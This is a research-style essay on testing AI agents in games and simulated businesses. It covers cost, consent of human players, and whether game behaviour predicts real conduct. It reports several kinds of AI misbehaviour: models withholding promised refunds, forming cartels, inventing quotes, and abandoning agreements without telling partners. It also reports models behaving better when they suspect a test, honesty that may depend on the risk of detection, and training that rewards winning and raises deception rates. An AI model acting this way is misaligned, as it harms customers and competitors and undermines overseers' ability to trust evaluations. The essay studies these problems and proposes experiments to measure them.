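Running agents for months is expensive. Four DeepMind agents took 27 hours and an estimated $520 in tokens to beat Minecraft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. That is about $4.80 per agent per hour. At that rate, running 50 agents continuously for 30 days would cost about $173,000, and ten repetitions would cost $1.7 million. Cheaper models would reduce the cost but might play differently.

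To study questions about a whole society, such as whether one group takes control, researchers need several separate worlds, as Zhang and Shang had in their study of elections. A single world provides only one run for these questions, however many agents it has. A thousand traders in one market all respond to the same prices and rumours, so a fraud in the first week could affect them all.

A private server can save time by running the game faster. RS-SDK normally updates the world every 600 milliseconds, but users can reduce this to 30, so that a month in the game takes 36 hours. A model that needs six seconds to think would miss 10 updates at the normal speed and 200 at the faster one, so a faster world may favour agents that plan less. Agents can partly avoid this problem by writing programs that keep acting while the model thinks.

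The interface also complicates comparisons with people, because an RS-SDK agent receives an exact description of its surroundings while a person has to find things on a screen. DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent would allow a fairer comparison because it sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* (Scarr, 2026) lists the limits of fast-responding agents among the subjects of the EVE research. Speed also complicated comparisons between agents and people in IBM's auctions.

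Repeating an experiment is hard when the world keeps changing. SpaceMolt released 798 versions of its game in 86 days, more than nine a day, so if an agent did better in March than in February, changes to the game may be the reason. Loopwork doesn't guarantee that its public server will keep players' data. RuneBench is easier to repeat because Bittker published its tasks as a package that others can run (Bittker, in *runebench*). Experiments in an offline copy of EVE would also be easier to repeat if DeepMind started every run from the same saved state.

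A game's owner could also use a legal notice to end a research project built on the game. Jagex, which owns RuneScape, has not approved RS-SDK. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee used GPT-6 Astra to build a RuneScape clone called Elderwood, which was not a research project. He closed it within days after a legal notice from Jagex, as GamesRadar+'s *ChatGPT employee makes a "RuneScape clone," immediately gets slapped by Jagex lawyers* reports.

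### People who did not agree to take part

Bittker's agents played on a separate server without people, but that doesn't protect people if the agents can also use the internet. An agent called Ender, which was short of iron bars for a quest, asked for help on the forum of the project that recreated the 2004 game. It wrote its thread as a paladin's diary, and forum members told it where to find ore, thinking it was a new player with an unusual style of role-play. The harm was small, but these people spent their time helping a program without knowing it.

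On a live server, people could lose much more. A UK judge ruled in January 2026 that RuneScape gold can count as stolen property, according to PC Gamer's *UK judge rules that RuneScape gold is fair game*. A former Jagex employee was accused of hacking 68 accounts and selling the gold, which Jagex valued at over $700,000. Players may also lose months of work to an agent that cheats them within the game's rules, without hacking their accounts.

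Agents could also affect people who never deal with them. In September 2026, cryptocurrency traders hoarded Robin Hood hats, a rare item in Old School RuneScape, and the price rose by about half in nine days (GamesRadar+'s *Crypto traders rigged the market of classic MMO Old School RuneScape*). Agents with enough gold could do the same, and because everyone on the server shares the market, asking only their trading partners for permission would leave out other buyers who are affected. Researchers would also need permission from the operator, Jagex, which bans automated play and recently banned over 6.2 million accounts, according to Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026).

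DeepMind's decision to start without live players avoids these problems for now. Moufarek and Bolton don't explain how people in EVE Frontier would agree to take part, or whether they would know which characters were agents. Telling them would be more honest, but it could change the results. When people knew an agent was in the game, they lied to Cicero more than to each other. One compromise, used in the Junior High Game, is to tell participants roughly how many agents to expect but not which players they are.

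Researchers could also return everything participants lose, but this would remove the lasting consequences that make a persistent world useful. A better option may be a separate server where everyone starts with a new character and knows in advance that agents can rob or deceive them. Losses there would be permanent, but nobody would risk a character they had spent ten years building.

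## Whether conduct in a game predicts conduct outside it

Researchers solve an ethical problem when everyone on a game server agrees that agents may rob them, but this consent also makes the results harder to apply outside the game. People who bluff at poker or betray an ally in Diplomacy don't necessarily cheat their employers. Likewise, an agent that lies to a simulated supplier could be playing a role, especially if it suspects that the supplier doesn't exist.

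In 2025 and 2026, sceptics objected that an agent's conduct in a game may not predict its conduct elsewhere, especially when discussing the vending-machine games. Others replied that an agent may not reliably tell a game from real work, and that training can make winning behaviour in a simulation habitual. Both sides have some evidence.

### What laboratory games predict about people

Economists had already had a similar argument about human volunteers. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Steven Levitt and John List argued that behaviour in a laboratory game depends not only on the player's character but also on who is watching, how much money is at stake, how the experimenter describes the situation and who chooses to take part. One of their examples was List's work with sports-card dealers, who repaid generous offers with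 better cards in the laboratory. At a real market, where they didn't know anyone was studying them, dealers from out of town reciprocated much less.

In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez compared people's behaviour in games with their behaviour elsewhere. Participants played several games about sharing and trust, had chances to help others outside the games, and reported how they had behaved in the past. Their choices in the games explained little about whether they helped others outside them or how they said they had behaved in the past.

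Games might predict a model's conduct better than a person's, because a researcher can run the same model hundreds of times in each setting instead of measuring a person once. But Levitt and List's concerns also apply to models, because an agent has nothing of its own at stake in a game and often has good reason to think someone will read what it writes.

A model's choices may also depend on how a game is described. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) changes only how the prompt describes seven simple economic games, keeping the payoffs the same, and checks whether choices under one description predict choices under another. Suppose a model shares money when the prompt describes a charity but keeps it when the prompt describes a bonus pool with the same payoffs. Its choices in the first game wouldn't predict its choices in the second, let alone its conduct in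 a job.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that cooperation varied between developers and between generations of models. A difference that appears across many games is unlikely to be a quirk of one game, but it could still be limited to how models behave in games.

### Models that suspect a simulation

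Newer models seem better at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better at this than earlier models, and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared even more aware than Claude Opus 4.6.

Suspecting that it is being tested could make a model behave better or worse. Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it harder for researchers to tell whether it behaved well in general or only when it thought an evaluator was watching.

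By contrast, while running its vending business, Claude Fable 5 considered not refunding a customer for a faulty item because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders say that a model behaved even worse when they told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody.

A model that treats a scenario as a test may behave more honestly in a safety test than it would in real use, because the test appears to grade honesty, and less honestly in a business game, because the game appears to score only money.

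But models also misbehave without mentioning a simulation. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning about whether to pay a customer called Bonnie the $3.50 refund it had promised her. Opus 4.6 weighed the time it would spend on her emails against the risk of bad reviews, changed its mind several times, and finally leaned towards keeping the money because "every dollar matters". It reasoned as if Bonnie were a real customer, though it may have suspected a simulation without saying so.

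Simulation awareness also doesn't explain why Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud. If it had been willing to do anything because nobody could get hurt, it should have been willing to defraud the insurer, which was simulated just like the customers.

Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended more on the risk of detection than on the harm. If so, the agent might behave well in a real job where an auditor could catch it and badly elsewhere. An experimenter could test this by offering the agent a fraud that is almost impossible to detect and a price agreement that a regulator will read. An agent limited mainly by the risk of detection should commit the fraud and refuse the agreement.

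Petersson compares the sceptical argument to saying that a person who kills a character in Grand Theft Auto is little cause for worry, because people can tell the game from real life. He and his co-founder doubt that models can do this as reliably. Developers train models in many simulations, and people often tell models that a simulation is real, so a model has reason to doubt such claims even when they are true. It might treat a real customer as part of a test. If models often suspect a test, it is less reassuring that they misbehave only when they suspect one.

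### Two tests of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5 gave a very different impression of the model than the Arena games that Andon Labs reported days later. The audit gave Opus 5 a score of 2.3 for overall misaligned behaviour, the lowest of Anthropic's recent models, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 also deceived less often than the other models in the audit, though the 2.3 score is not a rate of deception. It was also the best at resisting manipulation, according to Quartz (2026).

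TechFeed reports that Opus 5 formed cartels and invented quotes in the Arena. It also reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. But Opus 5 turned down one proposed price floor on the grounds that it might break US competition law.

Both results can be accurate, because a model can have the best average across many situations and still be the worst in one of them. Suppose an audit contains 1,000 ordinary conversations and 20 contests between businesses:

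| Model | Deceptive conversations | Deceptive contests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 (3%) | 10 (50%) | 40 |
| Newer model | 10 (1%) | 18 (90%) | 28 |

The newer model deceives less often overall, although a company that wanted an agent to compete with rivals would be better off with the older one. (These figures are invented.)

The length of a test also matters. If a model has a 0.1% chance of lying in each message, it will lie at least once in about 3% of 30-message conversations but in 95% of 3,000-message games. The Arena also gives an agent a profit motive, rivals and weak oversight all at once, as TechFeed points out. And members of a cartel can be completely honest with each other while their customers pay more.

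The two companies' tests differ on Fable 5 as well as Opus 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, behaved roughly comparably to Opus 4.8, while Andon Labs considered Fable 5 a step back. Neither company tested the models in a real business, so the disagreement doesn't show which test better predicts conduct in one. TechRepublic likewise cautions that the Arena result doesn't prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business.

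### Training models to win

Models in the Arena don't learn permanently from the game, so any habits they show there must come from earlier training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when training rewards success in a contest for attention. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, or social-media posts about news stories. Training worked as follows:

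1. The model reads a source text, such as a product description, and writes two messages about it. Its instructions tell it to stay truthful.
2. Twenty simulated people read both messages, write down what they think and choose one. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, each with a different persona.
3. The researchers train the model to make the more popular message more likely, along with the reasoning that led to it.

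The simpler of their two methods minimises:

L = −E[log π(m* | a)]

Here a is the source text, m* is the winning message and its reasoning, and π is the probability that the model gives to it. E averages over the examples. The second method, called text feedback, also trains the model to predict the readers' thoughts:

L′ = L − λ E[Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

tᵢ is what reader i wrote about the two messages, m₁ and m₂, and λ sets how much these predictions count. Neither formula includes a penalty for false claims, so a false claim that attracts readers gets the same reward as a true one.

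El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 source texts for each task and tested them on 1,024 others. GPT-4o then checked the messages for deception, meaning misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
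| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, a trained model reported 80 deaths from a bombing although the source article gave 78. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased.

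The abstract makes the sales result sound larger than it is. It reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales, but the 14% is relative and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods. The increase on social media was much larger, with Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripling.

Success and deception did not always rise together. Under the simpler method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its win rate hardly changed. Llama's social-media posts became more popular and less deceptive. El and Zou repeated the training with a second simulated audience, defined only by demographic details such as age and income. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

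In one check, people compared pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama and chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. That is 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% among simulated customers, so the model's persuasiveness carried over to people. But the participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and the check doesn't show whether false claims made the difference. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to punish a made-up claim that a simulated reader would believe.

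The test products were new to the models, so training had changed how they wrote sales pitches in general. This doesn't show that they would become less honest at other work, but El and Zou cite research by Betley and colleagues that supports the possibility. In that research, models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples also became harmful or deceptive outside that area. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a model rewarded for winning business games could also behave badly in other jobs, though neither tested this directly.

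Petersson says that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the company removed a part of Claude Opus 4.8's training that was meant to develop business skills. He gives this as the reason the model earned less than its predecessor. It might also explain why Andon Labs found fewer cartels, if earlier models had learned to collude while learning to do business. But Anthropic may have changed other things at the same time.

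### The same model in a game and at work

Direct comparisons of a model's honesty in a game and in real work are scarce. Comparisons of ability, such as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, are easier to find. Petersson told PYMNTS that agents did worse in the real shop mainly because human customers could talk to them. Anthropic's shopkeeper failed mostly by being too generous, which a ruthless performance in a simulation would not have predicted.

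A joint exercise in 2025 gives the sceptics some support. Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's, and found concerning behaviour from all of them in simulations, although none was "egregiously misaligned". The models had already been in public use for some time, which Anthropic took as some assurance against major surprises. But probably few were running businesses against rivals for months, so ordinary use may have given them little chance to form cartels.

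Andon Labs' real vending machines could provide a closer comparison. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in company offices, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Researchers could give the same model the same instructions in an office and in the simulation, then compare how often it invents a quote. A lone office machine would be less useful for studying cartels because it has no rivals to collude with.

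Trials in real businesses are also hard to repeat under the same conditions. Andon Labs put Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it lost about $6,000 before fixed costs. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, Gemini explained how to get a barista to apply it. Results improved after GPT-5.5 took over, but Gemini had managed the café during its opening publicity and GPT-5.5 had not.

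Petersson's answer is to copy a real business at a chosen moment. The copied agent keeps its history from the real business, but everything after that moment is simulated. His team tried this after a Gemini model running a radio station played a Nazi-era marching song at a listener's request. They gave the same request to four models, 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

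The copies gave a rough idea of how often this happens, while the real incident had shown only that it was possible. Even the models that always refused might sometimes play the song, because a model that plays it 10% of the time still has a 7% chance of refusing 25 times in a row.

Agents in these copies showed much less suspicion that they were in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. In a demonstration, an agent in a copied shop said that it was running a real store. Its answer doesn't prove that it would treat the customers as real, and suspicion may return during the long exchanges in which cartels develop.

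### Measuring a tendency separately from an ability

A model might behave differently at work than in a game because its priorities differ or because it can't carry out the same plan. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) separates tendencies from abilities using what it calls litmus tests. A litmus test presents a trade-off with no correct answer, unlike an ordinary benchmark, and its score measures which side the model favors.

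They built three of these tests:

- In one, an agent assigns workers to tasks and has to balance the total value produced against how evenly the workers share it.
- Another offers choices between money now and money later, and calculates the yearly interest rate that best explains the agent's answers.
- The last puts several agents in a market and measures how far they collude on prices.

Suppose one worker could produce $100 by doing every task, while an even division would produce $80. An agent that divides the work evenly might value equality, or it might have failed to discover who was more productive. To distinguish these explanations, Fish and colleagues also asked agents to pursue only efficiency or only equality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could do both well. GPT-4o gave more weight to equality when the models had to balance the two goals, so the difference probably reflects tendency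 rather than ability.

More patient models also tended to collude more, which fits the earlier calculation for the $2.15 price agreement. But the comparison covered only three models, all from 2024, and even a perfect match between two rankings of three models would happen by chance one time in six.

The litmus tests are also simulations, so they don't solve the problem of role-play. Their check on ability would still be useful in the Arena. If a model never forms a cartel there, researchers could instruct it to form one to see whether it can.

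### The objection about scale

Even a perfect measure of one agent's tendencies might not predict what a large group would do. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody has yet built a valid society of AI agents. They say its members must have their own objectives, live under shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over a long time. Economic simulations usually give agents their own objectives, but many contain only two agents and allow only fixed kinds of interaction.

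Larger platforms have a different weakness. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, outsiders can't easily tell whether an agent decided what to post or its owner told it to.

The objection is more serious for some claims than for others. A test with a single agent and a simulated supplier can show that a model sometimes invents quotes, but not whether a cartel would survive the arrival of 100 new sellers, or whether victims would warn each other and refuse to trade with a liar. Small games may therefore exaggerate some dangers and miss others. Lee and colleagues point out that a population of individually safe agents isn't necessarily safe. They also acknowledge that causes are harder to identify in more complex simulations, so researchers will probably need both small and large experiments.

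### An experiment to separate role-play from a stable tendency

To find out whether a model is playing a role, researchers should keep the decision the same and change what the model has reason to believe about it. They could choose a moment when an agent would save money by lying to a supplier but could also make a reasonable profit honestly. The same model would face this choice in three versions:

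- a business game, in which the prompt says that everyone else is simulated;
- a safety test, in which the prompt says that evaluators will check the agent's honesty;
- a copy of a real shop, with the agent's real history and no mention of a test.

The table shows how often an agent might lie under three different explanations (the percentages are invented):

| Explanation | Business game | Safety test | Copied shop |
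|---|---|---|---|
| It lies only as part of a game | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| It has a stable tendency to lie | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| It is honest only when it expects a check | 60% | 5% | 60% |

The safety test alone can't distinguish an agent that lies only in games from one that is honest only when it expects a check, and the business game can't distinguish any of these agents. Researchers would also need to look for signs that the agent suspected the shop was a copy, since it might then treat the shop as another game or safety test.

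The agent's goal should have the same wording in all three versions. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that agents became more aggressive when instructed to be, and stopped misbehaving when told that only their ethics counted. If the business game also had a harsher prompt, researchers couldn't tell whether the game or the prompt had caused the lies. They could follow one of Zhang and Shang's election experiments, which removed the instruction to survive and left the other rules unchanged.

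To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in lying from 60% to 40%, researchers would need to run each version of the experiment about 100 times. A solo year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810, so each version would cost about $81,000. Starting from a copied moment would be much cheaper because each run could end after a few messages. Researchers should copy several different moments, though, since 100 repetitions of one conversation show only how the model handles that conversation.

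Finally, they would have to compare the results with real work. They could publish a ranking of models by how often each lied in the copied shops, then run the same models in real shops with spending limits and have staff check every quote against the suppliers' records. If the models that lied most in the copied shops also lied most in the real ones, companies could use the cheaper test when deciding which model to trust with purchasing.
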